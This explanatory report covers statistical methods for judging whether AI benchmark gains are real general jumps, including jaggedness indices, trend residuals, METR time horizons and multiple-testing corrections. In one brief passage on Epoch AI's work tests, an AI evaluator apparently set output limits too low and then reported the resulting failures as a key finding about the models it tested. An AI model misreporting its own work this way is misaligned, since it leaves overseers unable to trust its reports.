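# Spotting real jumps among many uneven measures of AI capability

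## Uneven AI abilities and the question of a general jump

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers test a new model on dozens of benchmarks before release, outside testers run more, and the scores become the usual evidence that one model is better than another. A metric is any number that people track over time to measure what AI can do. Most metrics are benchmark scores, but a metric can also be the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

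Benchmark scores do not rise together. A new model may beat its predecessor by 20 points on one benchmark and by 2 on another, and score lower on a third. With hundreds of benchmarks in use, almost every release shows a large gain on at least one, so it is hard to tell whether AI ability in general has jumped or only a few scores have.

There are hundreds of benchmarks, partly because there are many abilities to test and partly because a benchmark can no longer separate the best models once they answer nearly everything correctly. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model of that name scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems; 99.9 percent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3; and 100 percent on ExploitBench, which covers the exploitation of software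 flaws. Even a much better model could not show a large jump on any of these. Replacements arrive quickly. Two months after that announcement, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark spanning eleven fields, from chip design to legal work, on which the best model scored 12 percent.

This turnover affects how progress looks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, a summary of tests at the research group Epoch AI, point out that designers often calibrate benchmarks to show how far the newest models have moved past older ones, not how they compare with people. The tasks also tend to be easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. The benchmarks in use at any moment are therefore mostly those where current models have begun to succeed but still have plenty of room to improve, which is where scores climb fastest.

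### The jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, called the boundary of AI ability a "jagged frontier" because it includes some tasks and excludes others that people find no harder. They ran a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and some had GPT-4 plus an overview of how to prompt it. On 18 subtasks involved in inventing a product and bringing it to market, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced work of 40 percent higher quality. The researchers also wrote a business case meant to be too hard for GPT-4, in which the right answer depended on reading a spreadsheet together with interviews. On that case, 84.5 percent of the consultants without AI answered correctly, compared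 with 60 and 70.6 percent in the two groups with GPT-4.

GPT-4 is long obsolete, and the gaps have moved. Mollick, one of the experiment's authors, has kept looking for them in newer models. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to rebuild a famously demanding 1941 literature course as a website. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game. The model fixed each fault within minutes of being told about it but found none of them unprompted. Mollick thinks the remaining weaknesses are now in taste and judgment rather than simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. They are presumably also harder to benchmark.

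### Putting a number on jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a preprint from Google DeepMind, propose a way to measure the unevenness. They take people as the yardstick, since a model seems jagged only insofar as its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human pattern. For each task they subtract the human average μ from the model's score x and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's own scores spread:

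z = (x − μ) / σ

A model with z = 1 on a task sits one standard deviation above the human average. Morris and colleagues clip z at a limit, for instance 3 in either direction, so that one wildly superhuman score cannot swamp the others. The resulting set of z-scores is the model's jaggedness profile, and the jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of that set:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

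Here N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average z-score. A model has J = 0 if it beats people by the same margin on every task or trails them by the same margin on every task.

The worked example compares two Google models on AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics competition, and on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, z-score | 1.99 | 2.29 | +0.30 |
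| Visual puzzles, z-score | −1.02 | 0.47 | +1.49 |
| Average z-score | 0.49 | 1.38 | +0.89 |
| Jaggedness index J | 1.50 | 0.91 | −0.60 |

The average rose by almost a full human standard deviation, but about five-sixths of that rise came from the puzzles, so it is weak evidence of a large general improvement. J fell because most of the gain was in the weaker ability, and it would have risen if that gain had been in the stronger one. A fall in J therefore doesn't show that progress was even. A perfectly even gain would raise the average and leave J unchanged.

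Saturation also distorts the comparison. A perfect score of 15 on the mathematics test corresponds to a z-score of only 2.50, so the newer model could have gained at most 0.51 there, whatever its real improvement. The baselines differ too, since the mathematics baseline is expert performance and the puzzle baseline is not. Morris and colleagues offer the example only to illustrate the arithmetic and leave the estimation of real profiles to later work, which will have to settle which tasks to include. They discuss choosing tasks by cognitive ability, by practical skill, or by what people use AI for, and the same model could have a smooth profile on one list and a jagged one on another.

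### Two models with nearly the same index score

Epoch AI's staff collected tasks they do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded AI models on them by the standard used for employees. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A score is the share of rubric items the output meets, and 100 percent means Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

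Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with 65 percent each. Hong and colleagues count a 65 percent score as a failed task, since a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work at that level. They also suspect that the models meet the easier rubric items first. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about those models.

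In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on the successors of both models and on four other models. None met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly tied for first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch fits to results on many benchmarks. On the work tasks, however, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. If the two rounds used comparable tasks, Anthropic's model had gained 17 points since the previous round and OpenAI's had gained none.

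Models with nearly equal overall scores can also differ on parts of the index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall and Fable 5.1 at 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

### Jumps, accelerations and breadth

A jump is a one-off rise that puts a new model well above the earlier trend on a metric, while an acceleration is a lasting increase in the trend's slope. Suppose a metric has gained 5 points with each release and stands at 50. On trend, the next three models would score 55, 60 and 65. If the first of them jumps an extra 15 points and the old pace then resumes, the scores are 70, 75 and 80. If the pace doubles instead, they are 60, 70 and 80. Both paths reach 80 at the third release, but by the fourth the accelerating metric is ahead, 90 to 85. No one can tell from the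 first new model alone whether its extra points are a small jump or the start of an acceleration.

Jumps also differ in breadth. A narrow jump affects only one metric or one group of related metrics, while a broad jump has a common cause that raises most abilities together, including ones nobody targeted. The invented figures below show how many points above or below trend a new model scores on each of ten metrics. Every column has the same random scatter, so only the underlying cause differs. The last column follows three successive releases.

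| Metric | Ordinary release | Narrow jump | Several narrow jumps | Broad jump | Broad acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | +2 | +2 | +22 | +10 | +6, +10, +14 |
| Research mathematics | −1 | −1 | −1 | +7 | +3, +7, +11 |
| Code repair | 0 | 0 | +20 | +8 | +4, +8, +12 |
| Large software projects | +3 | +3 | +23 | +11 | +7, +11, +15 |
| Finding security flaws | −2 | +18 | −2 | +6 | +2, +6, +10 |
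| Science questions | +1 | +1 | +1 | +9 | +5, +9, +13 |
| Legal analysis | −3 | −3 | −3 | +5 | +1, +5, +9 |
| Visual puzzles | +1 | +1 | +21 | +9 | +5, +9, +13 |
| Graphic design | −2 | −2 | −2 | +6 | +2, +6, +10 |
| Long-form writing | +1 | +1 | +1 | +9 | +5, +9, +13 |
| Average | 0 | +2 | +8 | +8 | +4, +8, +12 |

The model with several narrow jumps and the model with a broad jump both beat the trend by an average of 8 points. The first would attract more attention because it gained 20 points or more on four metrics, but its results on the other six are ordinary. The second gained on all ten metrics, by at most 11 points. The accelerating model's second release exactly matches the broad jump.

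Real cases are messier because nobody knows the true trend and related benchmarks overlap. Some rises are plainly narrow. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of runs at base difficulty. Few people would infer that legal analysis had improved at the same rate. Results on a benchmark made of varied work are harder to interpret. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8 percent of a set of real freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept, against 8.3 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The projects range from architecture to audio, so the near-doubling could have come from a general improvement or from a large improvement in two or three kinds of project.

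### Why breadth is hard to judge and why it matters

Sudden jumps have been easier to identify in the history of technology than in AI. When the research group AI Impacts searched for past jumps, it looked at single quantities with natural units, such as speed of travel or explosive power. A vehicle that goes twice as fast covers twice the distance in an hour, no matter who measures it.

General ability has no such unit. The 7.5-point gap between the two Claude models is a share of one particular set of projects. If many of those projects shared an obstacle, a small gain in ability would have cleared them together, and the same model would have gained less on a set with more varied obstacles. Combining many benchmarks lessens this problem but doesn't remove it, because somebody still chooses what to include and how much each part counts. Kan and colleagues deliberately left government, real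 estate and insurance out of GDPx, and they think it is a mistake to weight a general benchmark by share of the economy. Another designer could reasonably do the opposite and get a different curve. The z-scores of Morris and colleagues do supply a common scale, but it measures how much people differ from one another and covers only tasks that people can do.

These cases call for different responses. If only the security metric has jumped, people who defend computer systems have urgent work, but most others can keep their plans. A broad jump means that abilities no test measures have probably risen too, including dangerous ones. Forecasts depend more on whether the change is a jump or an acceleration. In the example above, the 15-point jump brings every later milestone forward by three releases. Doubling the slope halves the remaining wait for each milestone, so the most distant ones move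 the most.

People can make two opposite errors here. One is to mistake a cluster of narrow jumps for a general one. This is easy to do because announcements feature the largest gains, and readers seldom see the metrics that stayed on trend. Even a benchmark built for breadth doesn't reliably prevent this error. OpenAI designed GDPval to cover realistic tasks from a wide range of occupations, and Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Those muted effects are weaker evidence against a general jump than they may seem, since businesses can take years to adopt a tool that works, but the score alone clearly did not establish how general the ability was.

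The opposite error is to dismiss a general jump as noise. Suppose that scores on each of the ten invented metrics normally scatter around their trends with a standard deviation of 10 points. A jump of 8 points on every metric would then be unremarkable on any one of them, and a sceptic could explain away each in turn. But if the scatter is independent across metrics, the average of all ten has a standard deviation of only about 3.2 points (10 divided by the square root of 10), so a rise of 8 points is two and a half standard deviations. The scatter in AI benchmarks is unlikely to be fully independent, because many of them draw on the same skills. The more they overlap, the less averaging reduces the scatter, and the easier it is to make either error.

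## Measuring a jump on one metric

The ten invented metrics came with known distances from trend, but analysts have to estimate that distance for a real metric, usually from a few noisy past scores. The basic method is to fit a trend to earlier models' scores, extend it to the new model's release date, and subtract the predicted score from the actual one. Analysts can express this difference, called the residual, in years of progress or in multiples of the metric's usual scatter.

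Suppose a developer releases a model every three months, and the first eight score 22, 23, 29, 34, 43, 45, 48 and 56 percent on a benchmark. Least squares, the standard way to fit a straight line, minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Here the line rises 5 points per release, from 20 at the first to 55 at the eighth, so it predicts 60 for the ninth. If the ninth model scores 65, its residual (the actual score minus the predicted score) is +5.

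At 5 points per release the benchmark gains 20 points a year. A residual of 5 points is therefore worth a quarter of a year, which means the model reached 65 percent three months early. The usual scatter is the residual standard deviation:

s = √[ Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / (n − 2) ]

Here yᵢ is a past model's actual score, ŷᵢ is the score on the fitted line, and n is the number of past models. We divide by n − 2 rather than n because the fit already uses the data to estimate two quantities, the slope and the starting level. The eight squared distances add up to 24, so s is √(24/6), or 2 points, and the new model's score is 2.5 standard deviations above its prediction.

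A jump can be large in one unit and ordinary in the other. On a metric that gains 1 point a year, a 5-point residual equals five years of progress. But if scores on that metric also tend to vary by 5 points from one release to the next, a residual of that size is unremarkable.

### Years of progress in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, measured each jump in years of progress. The researchers wanted to know how often technologies had jumped far ahead of their trends, as a baseline for judging whether AI might do so. According to *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they gathered about ninety suggestions from acquaintances, from readers answering a public bounty, and from image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. They then looked for historical data on related metrics. They dropped many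 suggestions because they found no data, and ended with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

For each new record in a trend they calculated

discontinuity in years = (new value − last value) / past rate − years since last value

In the paper's example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. A new development then took it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years instead of 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For exponential trends, the same calculation works on the logarithms of the values.

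The past rate was the average rate over the period the researchers treated as the current trend. They reconsidered that period at each new data point, and generally recognised a faster trend only after two surprising ones in a row. The formula measures from the last record rather than from a fitted line. It would put the ninth model in the example about two and a half months ahead instead of three, mainly because the eighth model was already one point above the line.

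AI Impacts recorded every discontinuity of more than ten years and classed those of at least a hundred years as large. It found 88, of which 39 were large. The researchers then judged, case by case, whether the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point lay well outside any plausible continuation of it. They called discontinuities that passed this test robust. Only 20 of the 88 were robust, and the large ones among those 20 all came from ten events.

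| Event | Metric | Years of progress gained |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2600 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
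| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

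Five more events produced moderate robust discontinuities, of ten to a hundred years: the warship HMS *Warrior* (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), a set of pellets shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper (2009).

The size of a jump can depend heavily on the fitted trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ship size had been growing exponentially. But the size of British warships of the period followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens much faster, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that trend.

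Some of these jumps also began a period of faster progress. The record superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 material and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. The yearly gain in the airspeed record increased from 16 to 129 miles per hour around the time of the Fairey Delta 2's flight. Forecasts that assumed a return to the old pace after either jump would have been much too low for the next few years.

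Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one large robust discontinuity. AI Impacts calls its results a "loose upper bound" on how common such discontinuities are in similar trends, because the researchers picked trends where they expected to find jumps. The bound is loose partly because they examined some trends only over limited periods and may have missed jumps outside them. On average, only 1.4 percent of new data points in a trend were large robust discontinuities.

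Neither of the two AI trends in the collection had a discontinuity of more than ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an annual image-recognition contest, which the neural network AlexNet won in 2012 by a famously large margin. The chess result is based on a long record, but AlexNet could be compared with only two earlier years of contest results.

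### Why short trends mislead

AI Impacts required at least two earlier points before measuring a discontinuity. A straight line passes exactly through any two points, so there is no scatter to compare the third against, and the researchers had to rely on their own judgement of robustness. With more points, a calculation can partly replace that judgement.

Many people remember that 95 percent of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. By that rule the ninth model, at 2.5 standard deviations, has clearly jumped. But 1.96 is correct only for someone who knows the true trend and the true scatter, and here both are estimates from eight scores. The right comparison is the prediction interval, the range that should contain the next point 95 percent of the time if the old trend continues:

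ŷ₀ ± t × s × √[ 1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² ]

Here ŷ₀ is the predicted score, x₀ is the new model's position in time, and x̄ is the average position of the past models. Under the square root, the 1 stands for the new point's scatter and 1/n for uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term covers uncertainty about the slope, which matters more the further the line extends beyond the data. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom and replaces 1.96 to allow for error in s, an error that is larger in small samples.

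With eight evenly spaced points, t is 2.45. The positions run from 1 to 8 with an average of 4.5, and the new one is 9, so the last term is 4.5²/42, or 0.48. The square root is 1.27, and 2.45 × 1.27 is about 3.1. The new point is therefore outside the interval only if it is more than 3.1 residual standard deviations from the line. In the example that is 6.2 points, so the interval runs from 53.8 to 66.2 and includes the score of 65. If nothing had changed, a residual at least as large as this score's, in either direction, would occur about one time in ten.

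| Past points, evenly spaced | Residual standard deviations needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 2.3 |
| Unlimited | 1.96 |

Applying the 1.96 rule after eight points would produce a false alarm, in either direction, about 17 percent of the time instead of 5. The threshold also rises with the gap between releases, from 3.1 if the next model arrived three months after the eighth to 3.8 if it arrived a year after.

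The formula also assumes that the trend is straight, that the scatter around it stays the same size, and that each model's error is independent of the last. AI scores often break these assumptions. A straight line fitted to scores that curve upward will keep predicting scores that are too low, and successive models from one developer share training data and methods, so their errors can be related. The 95 percent figure applies only to a single metric chosen before anyone saw the result. Anyone who checks many metrics and reports the most striking one needs a stricter threshold.

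### Error in the scores themselves

Part of the scatter around a trend comes from the benchmark being finite. Its questions are a sample of those its designers could have written, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. If a model answers a share p of N questions correctly, and the questions are independent, the standard error of its score is

SE = √[ p(1 − p) / N ]

For 200 questions at 50 percent correct, the standard error is √(0.25/200), or 3.5 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval extends about 7 points either way. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. On a test of 15 questions, the standard error at 50 percent correct is 13 points.

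If the errors in two models' scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single score, or 5 points with 200 questions. Usually the errors are correlated, because both models answer the same questions and a set that happens to be hard lowers both scores. Comparing the models question by question accounts for this correlation and can detect smaller differences than comparing the two totals.

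Running a model again on the same questions helps less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined repeated attempts by 26 models at 228 software tasks. If each attempt had been an independent draw, about 60 percent of model-task pairs should have ended in all successes or all failures, but 83 percent did. A model mostly either can do a task or can't, so a sixth attempt adds little information to the first five.

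### How wide the intervals are for time horizons

Those 228 tasks belong to METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, times their successes, and has each model try the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a curve for each model that relates the chance of success to task length. In its original form the curve is

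ln[ p / (1 − p) ] = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are fitted separately for each model. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50 percent, which works out as 2 to the power α/β.

METR estimates the uncertainty by drawing random sets of tasks from its suite and refitting the curve each time. The 95 percent intervals used to reach about a factor of two in each direction, but they have since grown. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) put its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

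The interval for Opus 4.5 spans a factor of 11, or three and a half doublings. METR's long-run trend is one doubling of the time horizon every six to seven months, so the interval covers nearly two years of progress. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with an estimate 2.5 times as long. That is 1.3 doublings, or eight to nine months of progress, so on the central estimates Opus 4.6 arrived about six months early. That would be a sizeable jump, but the interval around either estimate is several times larger. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, since both models attempt the same tasks. Even so, according to the January note, there is little point in asking whether a model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best.

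The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none above 30 hours. When it released an enlarged suite in January, METR (2026) had already acknowledged that the suite contained relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the point where its curve falls to 50 percent lies at or beyond the edge of the data, and its position depends on a handful of tasks. Cotra adds that long tasks are more likely than shorter ones to have human times that were guessed rather than measured. When METR posted a result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

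The slope of the trend is more certain than any one model's level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The intervals for individual models widened by 14 percent, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

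An error of that kind does little to distort a measured jump if it affects all tasks equally, because it moves the trend and the new model together. Errors confined to the long tasks matter more, because only the newest models' results depend on those tasks. If the guessed times for long tasks were too high, the latest horizons would be too long and would look like a jump or an acceleration. METR raises this worry about its own estimate of how much progress accelerated in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

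### How steady progress makes a score leap

Suppose the sampling error were zero and the trend long. A score could still leap while the model's underlying ability rose at a constant rate, because scores can't go below 0 or above 100 percent and tend to move fastest in between. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the relationship with an S-shaped curve:

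score = σ( a(C − D) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When C equals D, the score is 50 percent. The steepness, a, is large when the questions are about equally hard, because a model that can answer one can answer most of them. The score then rises sharply as C passes D. It rises more gradually if the questions range from easy to very hard, because a is small.

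The scale has no natural unit, so Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older benchmark of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. They estimated the other values by fitting the formula to many models and benchmarks at once. They found that the capability of the leading models had been rising by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A rise of 0.55 units is about the distance from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

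In this hypothetical example, two equally difficult benchmarks have a = 10 and a = 3, and capability rises by exactly 0.55 each year.

| Year | C − D | Score if a = 10 | Score if a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.825 | 0% | 8% |
| 1 | −0.275 | 6% | 30% |
| 2 | +0.275 | 94% | 70% |
| 3 | +0.825 | 100% | 92% |

In the second year the steep benchmark rises from 6 to 94 percent and the gentler one from 30 to 70. Nothing unusual happened to the models that year. A straight line through the steep benchmark's first two scores would have predicted 12 percent for year 2, leaving a residual of 82 points.

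The remedy is to straighten the curve before fitting the trend. Rearranging the formula gives

ln[ score / (1 − score) ] = a(C − D)

The left side is the log-odds of the score. If capability rises steadily, the log-odds rise in a straight line, and a real jump shows up as a departure from that line. Dividing a change in log-odds by *a* converts it into capability units, and dividing the result by 0.55 converts it into years.

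Whether a rise in score counts as a jump can depend on a, so the two scores alone aren't enough to identify one. If a new model scores 70 percent where the best model three months earlier scored 30, the log-odds have risen by 1.69. If a = 10, that is 0.17 capability units, or just under four months of ordinary progress in three months, so the model is almost exactly on trend. If a = 3, it is 0.56 units, or just over a year of ordinary progress, so the model is nine months early.

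The value of a is hardest to estimate on new benchmarks, where it is most needed, because most models score near zero and the curve is flat there. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Log-odds also magnify sampling error at the extremes. With 200 questions, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.14 at a score of 50 percent but 0.30 at 6 percent, and the log-odds of a zero score are undefined. Multiple-choice tests need a further correction because guessing among four options gives an average score of 25 percent. Faulty questions can also keep a perfect model below 100 percent.

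The thresholds from the history of technology also fit AI poorly. On the capability scale, a ten-year jump at 0.55 units a year would be 5.5 units, about five times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. No single release is likely to come near that, and a model that arrived one year early would already be a major event. Months are usually a more practical unit for AI benchmarks.

### A stretch of the time-horizon scale that is nearly flat

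Time horizons seem to avoid the S-curve problem, since human working time has a natural unit and no upper limit. But METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption in October 2026. They used the models' successes and failures to estimate how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for the models, and fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty.

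The resulting curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are only slightly harder for AI than shorter ones. A model just good enough to complete 3-minute tasks half the time therefore needs only slightly more ability to complete 30-minute tasks half the time. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but it takes a much larger gain in ability. At METR's long-run pace, either step would count as nearly two years of progress.

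Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the bend was real by fitting their curves to some families of tasks and predicting results on the rest. Two versions of the flexible curve predicted better than the straight line on all twelve measures of accuracy. The improvement was too small to separate from chance for most individual models, so the evidence comes from the pooled results. The gains came mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from the GPT-4 era. The straight and flexible curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the finding is no reason to discount the long horizons of 2026.

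Nguyen and Fithian's results support METR's chart in one respect. Their estimates of the models' underlying ability, once rescaled, almost exactly match METR's published horizons. METR had forced a straight line through the flat stretch in the relationship between human time and difficulty, so its chart was in effect tracking ability. The chart is least reliable as a literal measure of minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the relationship could flatten or steepen again for tasks beyond the present limit of about 30 hours, if anyone manages to build them. If it flattened, a modest gain in ability could multiply the time horizon several times over.

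## How many jumps chance produces across hundreds of metrics

People who follow AI rarely look at a single metric chosen in advance. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collects developers' published scores for 354 model configurations across 148 benchmarks. Internal tests and outside evaluations add many more metrics.

Suppose an analyst tracks 300 metrics when a new model comes out, and the old trend continues on every metric, so each residual is pure scatter. For each metric, the analyst calculates a p-value, the chance of a residual at least that high if the trend continues, and flags the metric if the p-value is below 1 percent.

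Each flag is then a false alarm, and the analyst should expect 300 × 0.01 = 3 of them. If the residuals are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, and the chance of five or more is about 18 percent. An analyst who finds a metric with a "1 in 100" jump has therefore learned almost nothing about the model.

The size of the best result is just as misleading. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, the 1 percent threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above trend. The largest of 10 independent residuals averages 1.5 standard deviations, the largest of 100 averages 2.5, and the largest of 300 averages 2.9. The largest of 300 exceeds 3.6 in one release out of twenty. A residual of at least 3 standard deviations has a 1 in 740 chance of occurring on a metric chosen beforehand, but 3 is close to the average for the largest of 300.

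### When residuals have heavy tails

These figures assume that extreme residuals are as rare as the normal distribution implies. In practice they are more common, for at least two reasons.

One reason is that the analyst has to estimate the scatter. With eight earlier scores, as in the worked example, the ratio of the residual to its estimated prediction error follows Student's t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails than the normal distribution. Some of the 300 metrics will, by chance, have had unusually little scatter in their earlier scores, and on those a modest residual gives a large ratio. The other reason is that some metrics are less stable than others. A grader may misread a new answer format, or a benchmark may have a handful of questions that all depend on one tool. The last row below assumes that 15 of the 300 metrics have three times the usual scatter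 and that the analyst doesn't know which.

| Residuals on 300 metrics with no real jump | Expected false alarms above 2.33 | Average size of the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, scatter known | 3 | 2.9 |
| Normal, scatter estimated from eight scores | 9 | 4.7 |
| 285 normal, 15 with triple scatter | 6 | 5.2 |

The analyst can correct the second case by using the t distribution, which raises the 1 percent threshold from 2.33 to 3.14 and brings the expected number of false alarms back to 3. This does not fix the third case, because the analyst cannot tell which metrics are unstable from only eight scores each. When a benchmark with a short history shows a result of "5 standard deviations", the analyst should check the benchmark before the model.

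### Three corrections for many tests

The oldest remedy is to require stronger evidence for each metric. The Bonferroni correction does this by limiting the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false alarm across all the metrics. It divides the highest rate the analyst will accept by the number of tests. With a 5 percent limit and 300 metrics, the p-value cutoff for each metric is 0.05/300, or about 0.00017. The limit holds however the metrics are related, because the chance that at least one of several things happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances.

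Holm's procedure controls the same error rate and is slightly less strict. The analyst chooses an acceptable error rate α, sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, and compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), and so on. The analyst stops at the first p-value above its limit and flags only the metrics before it.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged metrics, with the share counted as zero if there are no flags. The analyst again sorts the p-values, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most (k/N) × α, and flags the metrics with the k smallest p-values. The table shows the results of all three procedures on ten invented p-values with α = 0.05.

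| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 0.0080 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 |
| 4 | 0.0220 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 |
| 5 | 0.0240 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 |
| 6 | 0.0410 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 |
| 7 | 0.1200 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.0350 |
| 8 | 0.3400 | 0.0050 | 0.0167 | 0.0400 |
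| 9 | 0.5500 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 | 0.0450 |
| 10 | 0.8100 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Six of the ten p-values are below 0.05. Bonferroni flags one of them and Holm flags two, stopping at the third because its p-value of 0.0080 is above the limit of 0.0063. Benjamini-Hochberg flags five, because it flags everything up to the largest p-value that is below its limit, which is the fifth. This includes the fourth, even though it is above its limit. If the same ten metrics had been part of a set of 300, with the other 290 p-values all above 0.05, none of the three procedures would have flagged anything.

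The gap between the procedures widens when there are many real effects. Efron and Hastie's textbook chapter *Large-Scale Hypothesis Testing and False-Discovery Rates* uses data on 6,033 genes in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 without. With both error rates set at 10 percent, Holm's procedure picks out 7 genes and Benjamini-Hochberg 28. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) shows the downside in a particle search simulated 3,000 times with α = 0.05, where 10 of the 50 classes of event contain a real signal.

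| Procedure | Real signals found, out of 10 | Runs with at least one false alarm | False share of what it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.0 | 85% | 20% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 4.9 | 22% | 4% |
| Bonferroni | 3.4 | 4% | 1% |

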